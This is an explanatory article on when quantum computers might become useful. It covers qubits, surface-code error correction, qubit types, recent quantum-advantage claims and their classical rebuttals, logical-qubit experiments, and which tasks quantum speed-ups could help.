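# When quantum computers could become useful, and what that would mean for technology, AI and security

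## What is a quantum computer, and what would make one useful?

A quantum computer is a machine that stores information in the states of quantum systems, such as single atoms or small superconducting circuits, and calculates by changing those states under the rules of quantum mechanics. For certain problems, these rules allow methods that need far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary, or classical, computer. Physicists recognized this possibility in the 1980s, when Richard Feynman proposed that a machine for predicting the behavior of many interacting particles should itself be quantum. Interest grew quickly after 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently and so break encryption that much of the internet relies on.

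Quantum computers with tens to hundreds of qubits now exist, but errors keep their calculations short. In *Mind the gaps*, Eisert and Preskill (2025) estimate that such machines could run fewer than 10,000 operations on pairs of qubits in a single calculation. A broadly useful machine would need to run about a trillion. They write that nobody knows when quantum computers will run applications of broad benefit to society.

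### Qubits, gates and interference

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, has two numbers called amplitudes, one for the outcome 0 and one for the outcome 1. Amplitudes can be negative, and in general they are complex numbers. Measuring the qubit produces 0 or 1 at random. The chance of each outcome is the square of the size of its amplitude, so the two squares add up to 1. Measurement also changes the qubit's state to match the bit that came out.

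A group of qubits has one amplitude for every string of 0s and 1s that measuring it could produce. Two qubits have four amplitudes, ten have 1,024, and n have 2^n. At 300 qubits, there are more amplitudes than atoms in the observable universe, which is why even modest quantum computers are hard to simulate on classical ones. But measuring those 300 qubits yields only 300 ordinary bits. Qubits are entangled when their joint amplitudes cannot be written as products of separate amplitudes for each qubit.

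A quantum program is a sequence of gates, operations that change the amplitudes in a fixed way. Some gates act on one qubit. The controlled-NOT gate acts on two, flipping one qubit if the other is 1, and can entangle them. The Toffoli gate acts on three qubits and flips one of them only if the other two are both 1. It does the job of AND in ordinary digital logic, so a quantum program that does arithmetic on large numbers uses a huge number of Toffoli gates. In the codebreaking calculations in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), these gates take up most of the computing resources and determine the running time.

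A single qubit can show where a quantum computer's power comes from. Suppose a qubit has amplitude 1 for the outcome 0 and amplitude 0 for the outcome 1. A common operation, the Hadamard gate, changes both amplitudes to 1/√2, so measuring the qubit now would give 0 or 1 with equal probability, like a fair coin toss. Applying the gate again without measuring first gives the outcome 1 contributions of +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel. The outcome 0 receives +1/2 twice, so its amplitude returns to 1 and a measurement always gives 0. A second toss of a real coin can't undo the first in this way, because probabilities, unlike amplitudes, can't be negative. Physicists call this cancelling and reinforcing of amplitudes interference.

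A quantum algorithm has to arrange its gates so that interference cancels the contributions to each wrong answer and adds up the contributions to the right one. Its designer must manage this without knowing the right answer in advance. Shor's algorithm succeeds because factoring contains a hidden repeating pattern that interference can bring out. Popular accounts often say that a quantum computer tries all answers at once. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, treats this as the mistake behind most other misunderstandings. It is easy to put qubits into an equal combination of all possible answers, but measuring them then returns one answer at random, which is no better than guessing.

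Most problems have no such pattern. For plain search through a list of candidates, the best quantum method, Grover's algorithm, needs a number of steps that grows with the square root of the number of candidates. This is a real gain, but Eisert and Preskill expect it to have little practical value for decades because the gates of an error-corrected quantum computer will run much more slowly than those of conventional chips.

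For the same reason, nobody can give one figure for how many times faster a quantum computer is. The advantage comes from how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, so a quantum computer can be slower on small inputs and faster on large ones. The speedup also depends on the best known classical method, and researchers have several times removed an expected quantum speedup by finding a better one.

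### Why errors are the main obstacle

Amplitudes are fragile. Information about a qubit can leak into its surroundings, such as nearby electric fields or warm objects, and this leakage, called decoherence, has the same effect as measuring the qubit too early. Gates are also slightly inaccurate, and on good hardware a two-qubit gate fails roughly once in 1,000 uses. If every operation had this error rate and any error spoiled the result, a 1,000-operation calculation would finish without an error about 37% of the time. A 10,000-operation calculation would do so about once in 22,000 attempts, and a million-operation calculation effectively never would.

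Repeating the calculation and keeping the good runs therefore works only for short programs. *Scalable logical qubits* (Troyer, Nayak and Martinis, 2026) puts the low end of practical usefulness at a little over 100 qubits with error rates around 10^-10, and large chemistry and codebreaking calculations at more than 1,000 qubits with error rates of 10^-15 or lower. Physical qubits, the actual atoms or circuits, have error rates ten million to a trillion times higher than these, and error correction has to make up the difference.

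Classical engineers can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. Quantum mechanics rules this out because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied, and measuring a qubit to check it destroys the combination of 0 and 1 it holds. Errors are also harder to correct because a qubit can drift by a small amount as well as flip outright. Quantum error correction stores the information of one logical qubit in the joint state of many physical qubits and measures only how those qubits relate to one another.

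The surface code is the best-studied scheme for quantum error correction, and it needs links only between neighboring qubits on a flat grid.

1. A square patch holds d × d data qubits, which carry the information, and d² − 1 measure qubits placed among them. The number d is the code distance. The smallest working patch, with d = 3, has 9 data qubits and 8 measure qubits.
2. Each measure qubit interacts with the data qubits around it, four in the interior of the patch and two at its edge. The control system then measures the measure qubit. The result gives the parity of the neighbors, meaning whether an even or odd number of them are 1, and reveals nothing about the stored information. Half of the checks detect swaps of 0 and 1 in this way. The other half make a matching comparison for phase flips, errors that change the sign between the two amplitudes. The measurement also forces a small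 drift to become either a full flip or no error at all.
3. The machine repeats the whole round of checks for as long as the calculation lasts, about once every microsecond on superconducting hardware. Repetition matters because the checks themselves can fail, and a single strange result does not show whether a data qubit or a measurement was at fault.
4. A classical program, the decoder, takes in the stream of results and estimates which errors most likely produced them. If the central data qubit of a 3 × 3 patch flips, the two checks beside it that detect flips change their result, which is easy to interpret. In larger patches many errors overlap, and different sets of errors can leave the same pattern.
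5. The control system usually records the correction in software and reinterprets later measurements accordingly, without touching the qubits.

The decoder has to process results as fast as the machine produces them, or a backlog builds up and every step that depends on an earlier measurement has to wait. In the Google experiment reported in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), a round took 1.1 microseconds and the decoder's answer arrived after 63 microseconds on average. The decoder was therefore almost 60 rounds behind, but the delay did not grow over a million rounds. A large quantum computer will need substantial classical computing hardware just for decoding.

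### The threshold, and the price of one logical qubit

Adding qubits to a patch lets the code correct more errors, but it also adds more components that can fail. Larger patches make fewer logical errors only if the physical error rate of the components is below a value called the threshold, and above it they make more.

John Preskill's *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021) explains why such a value exists. The logical qubit fails when errors and the decoder's mistaken corrections together form an unbroken chain from one side of the patch to the opposite side. Such a chain has at least d links, and at least half of them must be errors, because otherwise the decoder would have chosen the correct explanation, which involves fewer errors. If each qubit fails with probability ε, a particular chain of ℓ links has a probability of at most about ε^(ℓ/2) for each way of dividing it into errors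 and corrections. There are up to 2^ℓ such divisions, and the number of possible chains grows by up to a factor of 3 with each link. Multiplying these gives (36ε)^(ℓ/2). When ε is below 1/36, this product shrinks as chains get longer, so a wider patch is less likely to fail. The bound is crude and leaves out faulty checks, but a real machine's threshold also depends on whether the probability of each chain falls faster with length than the number of chains grows.

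For practical estimates, researchers use an approximate formula:

p_L ≈ A × (p / p_th)^((d+1)/2)

Here p_L is the chance of a logical error in each round of checks, p is the physical error rate, p_th is the threshold, and A is a constant taken from simulations. The exponent is (d + 1)/2 because a code of distance d can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors, so it takes at least one more to cause a logical error. The patch contains 2d² − 1 physical qubits.

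Daniel Litinski, in *A Game of Surface Codes* (2018), uses A = 0.1 and p_th = 0.01. Take a physical error rate of 0.001 and a target of 10^-12. The ratio p/p_th is then one tenth, and the formula becomes 0.1 × 10^(−(d+1)/2). To reach 10^-12, (d + 1)/2 has to equal 11, so d = 21, and the patch needs 2 × 441 − 1 = 881 physical qubits. The same calculation with other physical error rates gives very different prices:

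| Physical error rate | Ratio to threshold | Code distance needed | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1/2 | 73 | 10,657 |
| 0.002 | 1/5 | 31 | 1,921 |
| 0.001 | 1/10 | 21 | 881 |
| 0.0001 | 1/100 | 11 | 241 |

Getting just under the threshold is therefore not enough. A machine at half the threshold error rate needs twelve times as many physical qubits for each logical qubit as one at a tenth of it. The suppression factor is how many times smaller the logical error rate becomes each time d increases by two, which in the formula equals p_th/p. Google measured a suppression factor of 2.14 in 2024, close to the top row of the table. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues measured about 12 on trapped ions with a related code in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (2026). On the same ion data, the factor ranged from 7 to 12 depending on the decoder.

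If each logical qubit has an error rate of 10^-12 per round of checks, a machine with 1,000 logical qubits is likely to have a logical error after about a billion rounds. At one microsecond a round, that takes about 17 minutes. Longer calculations need a lower error rate and larger patches.

The formula's 1% threshold is a round number. Simulations in *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) found 0.7 to 0.8% for one common decoder, within a range of roughly 0.7 to 1.1% for different noise models. With a threshold of 0.7% and everything else unchanged, the worked example needs d = 27 and 1,457 physical qubits. A more serious weakness is that the formula assumes errors are close to independent. When the Google team ran a simpler code at large distances, the logical error rate stopped falling at about 10^-10. About once an hour, a burst of errors hit some 30 neighboring qubits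 at once, for reasons the team did not understand. If a machine has bursts like these, adding qubits according to the formula will not lower its logical error rate to 10^-12.

The 881 physical qubits only protect one logical qubit, and computing with it takes additional resources. The surface code can perform some gates, called Clifford gates, with few extra resources, but a classical computer can efficiently simulate any program that uses only those. A Toffoli gate can't be built from Clifford gates alone. It takes more resources because it usually requires magic states, specially prepared qubits that the machine has to produce to a high standard and then use up. Allowing for such extras, Eisert and Preskill estimate about 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit in a similar example, or a million for a machine with 1,000 logical qubits.

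Better designs can reduce the number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit. A design by Babbush and colleagues fits 1,200 logical qubits into fewer than 500,000 physical ones, about 400 each, partly by packing stored logical qubits more densely. One code from another family, the quantum low-density parity-check codes, stores 12 logical qubits in a block of 144 data qubits, while a surface code of the same distance would store only one in that many. These codes need links between distant qubits, which are hard to build on a chip.

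Experimenters have applied the term "logical qubit" to demonstrations with only a few rounds of error checks, and to ones in which they discard every run that shows an error, which doesn't work for long programs. Troyer and colleagues propose a stricter standard, the scalable logical qubit. It requires repeated error correction throughout the calculation, a complete set of gates with real-time decoding, an error rate that falls predictably as physical qubits are added, and a credible way to build hundreds or thousands of copies.

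### Types of qubit

Developers are pursuing several kinds of physical qubit, which differ greatly in speed. Babbush and colleagues divide them into fast-clock machines, where a round of error correction takes about a microsecond, and slow-clock machines, where it takes 100 microseconds or more. Other things being equal, a one-hour calculation on a fast-clock machine would take about four days on a slow-clock one. A slow-clock machine can make up some of that time by using more qubits. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a fast-clock machine would need to set aside 25,000 physical qubits to make half a million magic states per second, while a slow-clock machine would need to set aside 2.5 million.

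The table draws mainly on Kaneko's comparison of five leading types of qubit in *Metrology for Quantum Hardware Standardization* (2026). The sixth type, the topological qubit, is less likely to succeed. According to *The Role of Quantum Computing in Advancing Scientific High-Performance Computing* (2025), it would store information in Majorana fermions, quasiparticles that arise from the collective behavior of electrons in special materials.

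| Type | What holds the qubit | Main strength | Main weakness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting | A small electrical circuit without resistance | Fast gates | Needs cooling to about 0.02 degrees above absolute zero | Fast clock; two-qubit gates take tens to hundreds of nanoseconds |
| Trapped-ion | A charged atom in an electric field | Very stable, and any ion can interact with any other | Slow operation | Slow clock; two-qubit gates take about 10 to 200 microseconds |
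| Neutral-atom | An uncharged atom held by laser light | Large arrays that can be rearranged | Slow movement and readout of atoms | Slow clock, although the gates themselves take about a microsecond |
| Photonic | Light | Little disturbance from the surroundings, even at room temperature | Loss of photons | Fast clock, set by the light source and optical switches |
| Silicon spin | An electron in a silicon chip | Tiny, and suited to existing chip factories | Few working qubits so far | Fast clock; two-qubit gates take tens to hundreds of nanoseconds |
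| Topological | A collective state of electrons in a special material | Built-in resistance to errors, if it works as intended | The least proven approach | Not yet established |

Neutral-atom computers have quick gates but can still have a slow clock speed, because each round of error correction also includes moving atoms into place and photographing the array to read it out. Kaneko finds no type of quantum computer superior on every count and thinks it plausible that several will coexist. Eisert and Preskill also decline to pick a winner, and point out that neutral atoms attracted little attention only a few years ago.

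### Four milestones that headlines confuse

News reports describe quite different achievements as the arrival of useful quantum computing. The least demanding is quantum advantage, in which a quantum computer performs a defined task better than the best known classical method, even if the task has no practical use. In the standard example, random circuit sampling, the machine applies randomly chosen gates to its qubits and outputs the resulting bit strings. Google has done this with 103 qubits and 40 layers of two-qubit gates, which is beyond what classical supercomputers can simulate directly, but the strings were useful only for testing the machine. This kind of advantage can also disappear when someone improves the classical method.

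To be useful, a quantum computer must outperform classical computers on a problem whose answer somebody wants. Babbush, King and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* that the answer must also be checkable, at least by a second quantum computer or an experiment. Random circuit sampling doesn't meet this condition, so running it on a bigger machine doesn't bring a useful result closer. In late 2025, Babbush and colleagues judged that no quantum application had yet conclusively shown an advantage on a problem of real-world consequence. The closest candidate they identified was generating certified random numbers, which still had limited impact.

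DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, calls a quantum computer "utility-scale" if its computational value exceeds its cost. A laboratory could achieve a useful advantage by settling a real question in physics with a quantum computer, yet spend far more on the machine than the answer was worth. To be utility-scale, the machine would have to do enough valuable work to cover its cost.

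The remaining milestone is a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, one that can break the public-key encryption now in wide use. Whether a machine qualifies depends on its size, its reliability and how long it takes to run one particular calculation. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies* estimates that breaking the elliptic-curve keys that protect Bitcoin would take 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. A machine that could do this would also have a quantum advantage, since no classical computer can.

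Quantum computers could become useful before or after they can break codes. At the low end that Troyer and colleagues describe, a machine with little more than 100 logical qubits might be worth its cost in materials research, with less than a tenth of the logical qubits required in the Bitcoin estimate. Codebreaking might come first if a government that wanted to read a rival's messages paid more for a machine than any chemical company would.

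## What have quantum computers shown so far?

Since 2019, several teams have run quantum calculations that nobody could reproduce on a classical computer at the time. These calculations used little or no error correction and answered no practical question. Since 2024, experimenters have also corrected errors well enough that enlarging a logical qubit makes it more reliable. The best error-correction results come from a single logical qubit that stored information without computing anything. Nobody has yet combined these two advances in a useful calculation.

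### Google's 2019 claim and the classical reply

In 2019, Google ran random circuit sampling on a 53-qubit superconducting chip. The chip produced a large set of bit strings in 200 seconds. The team estimated that the best available classical method would need 10,000 years for the same task.

Such output is hard to check. Interference makes some strings more likely than others, so a working machine should return the likely ones more often. To score a set of samples, researchers calculate the ideal probability of each string that came out, average these probabilities, multiply by 2^n (the number of possible strings for n qubits) and subtract 1. A perfect machine scores about 1, and pure noise scores about 0. *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (Manabe, Gu and Pan, 2026) reports that the largest circuits in the early experiments scored only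 around one thousandth. Even that score was extrapolated from easier circuits, because nobody could calculate the ideal probabilities for the hardest ones.

The figure of 10,000 years was for one classical algorithm, and researchers soon found better ones. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) trace these improvements in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*. Other researchers first estimated that a supercomputer could do the task in two and a half days. Tensor-network methods turn each gate into a small table of numbers and multiply the tables in an order that keeps the intermediate results small. Improvements to these methods cut the time to days on a small cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs), then to hours and minutes. Eventually a team using classical computers produced better samples in less time than Google's chip had taken. Classical methods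 also caught up with early photonic experiments and with a 127-qubit simulation of interacting spins, but not with Google's later 103-qubit run.

### Quantum Echoes

Google's next major claim was about a computation that produced a number another machine could check, instead of random strings. *Observation of constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodicity*, published in Nature in October 2025, describes the technique, which Google calls Quantum Echoes and ran on its 105-qubit Willow chip.

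The program applies a random circuit, disturbs one qubit and then applies the circuit in reverse. The disturbance keeps the qubits from returning to their starting state, and measuring another qubit shows how far the disturbance has spread. The team ran this forward-and-back loop twice. The different paths the disturbance takes then interfere with one another, which makes the approximations that classical programs normally use fail.

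Willow took about two hours to run each 65-qubit circuit. The team estimated that a tensor-network calculation on the Frontier supercomputer would take 3.2 years, about 13,000 times as long. This estimate could fall, as the 2019 estimate did. The output is easier to check, though, because it is an average that a second quantum computer could also measure. The researchers also applied the technique to two molecules, with 15 and 28 atoms. A classical computer could simulate both experiments, so the part of the work closest to a practical use had no quantum advantage.

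### IBM's 15-minute calculation

On July 30, 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced that a 70-qubit calculation lasting about 15 minutes had met the criteria for quantum advantage, and declared the field "firmly in the quantum advantage era". The task was again to sample bit strings, but Martiel, Chung and colleagues designed the circuit so that they could judge the machine's performance without simulating the circuit (*Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, 2026).

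1. The team chooses a random circuit made only of Clifford gates. These are easy to simulate, so the team can measure the fidelity, a number from 0 to 1 for how close the machine's state comes to the ideal one.
2. Extra check qubits look for errors during the run. The team throws away every run in which a check finds one.
3. The team inserts T gates, single-qubit gates outside the Clifford set, to make the circuit hard to simulate. These can go only where they leave the checks undisturbed.
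4. T gates can turn a harmless error into a harmful one. The team works out the largest loss of fidelity this could cause and subtracts it from the measured value, which gives a guaranteed minimum for the hard circuit.

The guarantee depends on some assumptions about the device, including that T gates add no noise. That assumption is reasonable on IBM's chips, where the control software carries out a T gate by shifting the timing reference of later pulses. The method also does not allow someone who has only the bit strings to confirm that a quantum computer produced them.

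The 70 qubits were logical qubits only in a loose sense. Each was a single physical qubit, and the 27 check qubits around them could detect errors but not correct them. The run yielded 2,051 samples in 16.1 minutes, with a fidelity of at least 0.284.

Within weeks, Manabe and colleagues responded with a classical simulation that calculated the exact probabilities of all 2,051 published strings in 37.3 minutes on 256 GPUs. They could take a shortcut because the 70 qubits formed an open line. Simulating the whole line forward in time could require storing 2^70 numbers. Their program instead moved along the line from one end to the other, processing each qubit's full history in turn, and never had to store a table of more than 2^35 numbers. The number of T gates did not affect the computing resources needed.

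Producing new samples is a different task from calculating the probabilities of known strings. To match the hardware's fidelity, a classical computer would need to calculate only about 28% of its samples properly and could fill in the rest at random. Manabe and colleagues estimated that this would take 10.6 minutes on the same GPUs. Their probability calculations also supported IBM's account of the experiment, since the published strings scored about 0.35, in line with the guaranteed minimum.

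IBM's team then joined the ends of the line into a ring, which blocks the sweep, and published a 64-qubit version. Manabe and colleagues agreed that their exact methods could not handle it in practice. In November 2026, Qiu and colleagues produced samples for this version on eight GPUs. They also did so for an older 70-qubit circuit, which contained no T gates and was difficult because of an unusual final measurement.

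| IBM circuit | Quantum result | Fidelity of the hardware | Classical reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 qubits in a line, no T gates | 1,726 samples in 32.5 minutes | About 0.37 | As many samples from the ideal distribution in 21 minutes on 8 GPUs |
| 70 qubits in a line, 468 T gates | 2,051 samples in 16.1 minutes | At least 0.284 | Probabilities of all published strings in 37.3 minutes on 256 GPUs |
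| 64 qubits in a ring, 314 T gates | 1,389 samples in 14.5 minutes | At least 0.349 | 1,389 samples with a fidelity of at least 0.908 in 14.4 minutes on 8 GPUs |
| Revised 64-qubit ring, with more early T gates | Posted in response to the classical samples | At least 0.162 | Beyond the methods of Qiu and colleagues |

For the circuit without T gates, the experimenters had estimated that a classical computer would need up to 10^25 seconds, more than 20 million times the age of the universe. Qiu and colleagues found that half of the output bits behave like fair coin tosses, and that the other half follow from a state small enough to fit in the memory of two GPUs.

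The weakness of the 64-qubit circuit came from its checks. Good checks cover almost every point in a circuit, and T gates can go only at the points left uncovered, which are mostly near the end. Of the 314 T gates, 278 were in the last ten of 73 layers and only one was in the first 50. T gates so close to the output do little to make the circuit harder to simulate on a classical computer.

The revised circuit has 35 T gates in its first 35 layers, but fewer checks and a much lower guaranteed fidelity. Qiu and colleagues do not think this trade-off is unavoidable. As of November 2026, the circuit behind the July announcement no longer showed a clear advantage, and the revised one was still open to attack.

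Google researchers reported a different kind of evidence the same month, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026). They won 98.30% of the time in a two-party game that classical players can win at most 88.89% of the time. The classical limit is a mathematical result about players who cannot communicate, so a better algorithm can't overturn it, and it is unrelated to how fast an ordinary computer can calculate.

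None of these experiments did commercially useful work. Quantinuum, which builds trapped-ion machines, acknowledges in *Real Time Error Correction at Increased Scale* (2026) that no quantum computer without error correction has shown a broadly accepted, repeatable advantage on an industrial workload.

### Error correction from Willow to Helios

Google measured its 2024 suppression factor of 2.14 on the Willow chip by storing one logical qubit in surface-code patches of distance 3, 5 and 7. The largest patch used 101 physical qubits and had a logical error rate of 0.143% per round of checks, according to *Quantum Technologies* (2026). At that rate, an error occurs about once every 700 rounds, which take less than a thousandth of a second. The logical qubit still kept its information 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip, which was a milestone.

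The lowest logical error rate in these experiments is 0.0005% per round, which Lavasani and colleagues reported in October 2026 on Helios, Quantinuum's 98-qubit trapped-ion computer. They prepared a logical qubit in a known state, ran 20 rounds of checks, measured it and counted how often the decoded result was wrong. They used a color code, which, like the surface code, protects one logical qubit in a flat patch, but allows simpler logical gates.

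| Code distance | Physical qubits | Runs | Failed runs | Logical error rate per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 0.055% |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 0.0038% |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 0.0005% |

The headline number therefore depends on three failures. The team gives a likely range of 0.0003% to 0.0009%, and one of its other decoders got five runs wrong on the same data. The general trend is more certain, since the two smaller codes failed many more times.

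Part of the improvement came from dealing with leakage, in which an ion leaves the two states that represent 0 and 1. A leaked ion can spoil every gate it takes part in until it returns to those states. The Helios team used laser pulses during the calculation to return most leaked ions. This reduced the logical error rate by a factor of four at distance 3 and eight at distance 5, compared with only swapping ions out of the code.

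Willow's error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 with each step up in code distance, and Helios's fell by about 12. If improvement continued at those rates until errors reached one in 10^12 rounds, Willow's surface code would need 7,937 physical qubits per logical qubit, at distance 63. The color code on Helios would need 661, at distance 21. Both extrapolations are unsafe because bursts of errors like those Google saw could stop the improvement. Helios is also far slower, with rounds that last milliseconds.

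### What the headline figures leave out

A count of logical qubits means little without the code distance. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* that the neutral-atom company Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms in September 2026. Its code has distance 2, so it can detect a single error but not correct it. A check can reveal that one of the code's qubits has probably flipped, but not which one, so the experimenters have to discard the run and start again.

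Quantinuum's results show how much the number of logical qubits depends on the code. In *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even* (2026), its researchers used a code that needs only two extra physical qubits to detect errors. This gave them up to 94 logical qubits on the 98-qubit Helios computer, according to a summary by quantum.security. They had 48 on Helios when they added enough protection to correct errors, at distance 4. The distance-7 color code uses 73 physical qubits for each logical qubit, so Helios has room for only one.

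The largest neutral-atom demonstration used up to 96 logical qubits at distance 4, according to *Neutral atom quantum computing* (2026). The same group found that enlarging a surface code to distance 5 reduced errors by a factor of 2.14. Willow's factor was also 2.14, but the two measurements are not equivalent because the atom experiment lasted only four rounds and used information about which atoms had gone missing.

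Experiments that correct errors can report lower error rates if the team also discards doubtful runs. In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026) stored two logical qubits in a 20-qubit block on Helios. The error rate was 0.0046% per logical qubit per round. Discarding the 0.4% of runs in which the decoder was least confident reduced it fivefold, to about 0.0009%.

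Discarding runs matters little in a 20-round test of two logical qubits, but a large machine would lose almost all of its runs. The team's discard rate works out at about one in 10,000 per logical qubit per round. At that rate, fewer than one run in 20,000 would survive 100 rounds with 1,000 logical qubits. IBM's 64-qubit experiment, which also discarded runs with detected errors, kept only about one in 2,600. That is practical for a short circuit on a superconducting chip because the chip can repeat the circuit so quickly.

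The 0.0005% figure is for a logical qubit at rest. Lavasani and colleagues also tested gates on pairs of logical qubits at distance 5 and measured an error rate of 0.007% per gate. Physical qubits on the same machine had an error rate of 0.095% in the same test, so encoding reduced the error rate by a factor of about 13. Helios did not have enough qubits to repeat the test at distance 7.

These were all Clifford gates, but a useful program also needs magic states, and Lavasani and colleagues have yet to show that the errors in these states fall as the code grows. Google prepared magic states on a superconducting chip by a different method, published in Science in October 2026. The Helios team also decoded its results after the experiment finished, which would be too late in a useful program. Quantinuum and Nvidia have separately demonstrated real-time decoding on GPUs.

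The Helios test ran for 20 rounds, which may be too few to reveal problems that build up slowly. In *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026), researchers ran a logical qubit on an IBM chip for up to 101 rounds. The error rate rose from 0.33% per round in the first part of the run to 0.84% in the last. Over the same period, the benefit of going from distance 3 to distance 6 fell from a factor of 2.4 to 1.2, where 1 would mean no benefit. Leakage may be the cause. Helios showed no such rise over its 20 rounds, and its errors were linked only between neighboring rounds, but this doesn't show how it would behave over thousands.

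Complete programs on logical qubits are still small. Quantinuum and JPMorganChase have run an optimization algorithm on 12 logical qubits, using 97 physical qubits and 2,132 physical two-qubit gates. Quantum.world reports that the researchers used fault-tolerant components but did not show that the whole calculation was fault-tolerant.

### The distance to useful work

Teams report different things, so a common test for all machines is useful. In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) ran random circuits of increasing size on several machines, counting one operation for each single-qubit rotation and two for each controlled-NOT gate. A machine's score is the size of the largest circuit it can run with a quality above about 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The circuit also has to be reasonably wide and deep, so a long program on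 one or two qubits cannot produce a high score.

Helios scored 1,504, Willow 216 and IBM's Boston chip 204. Many of the team work at Quantinuum, and the test favors machines like Quantinuum's, in which any qubit can interact with any other. Willow ran operations about 66,000 times as fast as Helios, but only in its smaller circuits.

The researchers then ran the test on logical qubits on Helios, and the score fell to 40. They used a simple error-correcting code that they had not chosen for performance. They also had to build each rotation from Clifford and T gates, and every T gate used up a magic state. For now, the machine can run larger circuits of this kind without error correction than with it. But the physical error rate then limits the score, and Proctor and colleagues would be surprised if anyone got far beyond 10,000 without error correction.

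The team converted published resource estimates for two well-studied problems into the same units, to compare these scores with what useful work would require. Calculating the energy of FeMoco, a molecular cluster that helps bacteria turn nitrogen into ammonia, would need a score of about 340 million. Factoring a 2,048-bit number, a standard codebreaking task, would need about 250 million. The conversion is approximate, but Proctor and colleagues put the gap at a factor of about 100,000, so an error of a factor of two or three would hardly matter.

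Researchers disagree more about the error rates that the first useful programs will need. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) gives about 10^-6 per logical gate for programs of a million operations. Berthusen and colleagues expect valuable calculations at 10^-6 to 10^-8, while Troyer and colleagues think usefulness starts at around 10^-10. The table below combines results from different machines, and no single computer has achieved all of them.

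| Measure | Best results in these experiments | Rough need for useful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits | 98 on Helios, 105 on Willow, 156 on IBM Boston | 100,000 to a million, at about 1,000 per logical qubit |
| Logical qubits that only detect errors | 94 on Helios, 30 at Infleqtion | Not suitable for long programs |
| Logical qubits with error correction | 48 on Helios and up to 96 in neutral atoms, both at distance 4 | Just over 100 for the easiest tasks, more than 1,000 for large ones |
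| Logical error rate per round, in storage | 5 × 10^-6, for one logical qubit on Helios | 10^-10 to 10^-15 |
| Logical error rate per gate | 7 × 10^-5, for Clifford gates on Helios | 10^-6 to 10^-10 for the first useful programs |
| Operations in one circuit, on physical qubits | 1,504 on Helios | About 3 × 10^8 |
| Operations in one circuit, on logical qubits | 40 on Helios | About 3 × 10^8 |

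## Which useful tasks could a quantum computer speed up, and would that speed up technology?

A quantum computer could be far faster than any ordinary computer at a few tasks, mainly breaking some kinds of encryption and predicting how electrons behave in molecules and materials. For search, optimization and financial modeling, the speedup is usually smaller, and slow quantum gates can cancel it. Chemistry is the most promising useful application, but the methods that run on ordinary computers keep improving. In January 2026, a group of chemists used such methods to reach an answer that researchers had for a decade treated as a goal for quantum computers.

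### How the speed-up varies by task

Quantum speed-ups grow with the size of the problem, but at very different rates. With an exponential speed-up, each extra particle in a simulation might double the work for a classical computer but add only a little for a quantum one. With a quadratic speed-up, a quantum computer needs about a thousand steps where a classical one needs a million.

| Task | Speed-up over known classical methods | Main obstacle |
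|---|---|---|
| Predicting how a quantum system changes over time | Exponential in hard cases | Needs a large error-corrected machine |
| Finding the lowest energy of a molecule | Exponential over exact methods, but not established over the best approximate ones | Approximate methods are often good enough |
| Breaking public-key encryption with Shor's algorithm | Exponential | Needs a large error-corrected machine |
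| Solving certain systems of linear equations | Exponential in special cases | Loading the data and reading out the answer |
| Search, optimization and estimates from random sampling | Usually quadratic | Slow quantum gates |
| Searching a stored database | Quadratic in the number of lookups | Loading the data |

The data problem affects many proposals for business use. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) compares one modern GPU-class chip with an imagined quantum computer that has 10,000 logical qubits and takes 10 microseconds per logical gate. The quantum computer could take in about 1 gigabit of data per second, while the chip could take in 10,000. If a problem consists mostly of reading through data, the chip will be faster whatever quantum algorithm is used. Quantum computers suit problems with a short description and a very long calculation, such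 as simulating a molecule.

The exponential speed-up for molecules may also depend on the task. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) explains that finding a system's lowest-energy state, or ground state, is believed to be hard in general even for quantum computers. Quantum computers can easily cool a system until it settles in a local minimum, where no small change lowers its energy. This is hard for classical computers if, as most researchers believe, they cannot efficiently simulate quantum ones. Real materials often settle in local minima too, so this may be the more natural task, but most quantum chemistry studies have aimed at ground states.

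### Grover's algorithm

Many of the proposed uses outside chemistry build on Grover's algorithm, which finds a candidate that passes some test. An example with four candidates is enough to show how it works.

1. The machine puts its qubits into an equal combination of all four candidates, each with amplitude 1/2.
2. It applies the test to the whole combination. This flips the sign of the correct candidate's amplitude, which becomes −1/2, and leaves the other three at 1/2.
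3. It then reflects every amplitude about the average, which is now 1/4. The three wrong candidates are 1/4 above the average, so they move to 0. The correct one is 3/4 below it and moves to 1.

A measurement now always gives the correct answer, after one use of the test. With N candidates, each round adds at most about 2/√N to the correct amplitude, so the machine needs about 0.79 × √N rounds. For a million candidates, that is 785 rounds, while a classical search needs 500,000 tests on average. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better when the problem has no structure to exploit.

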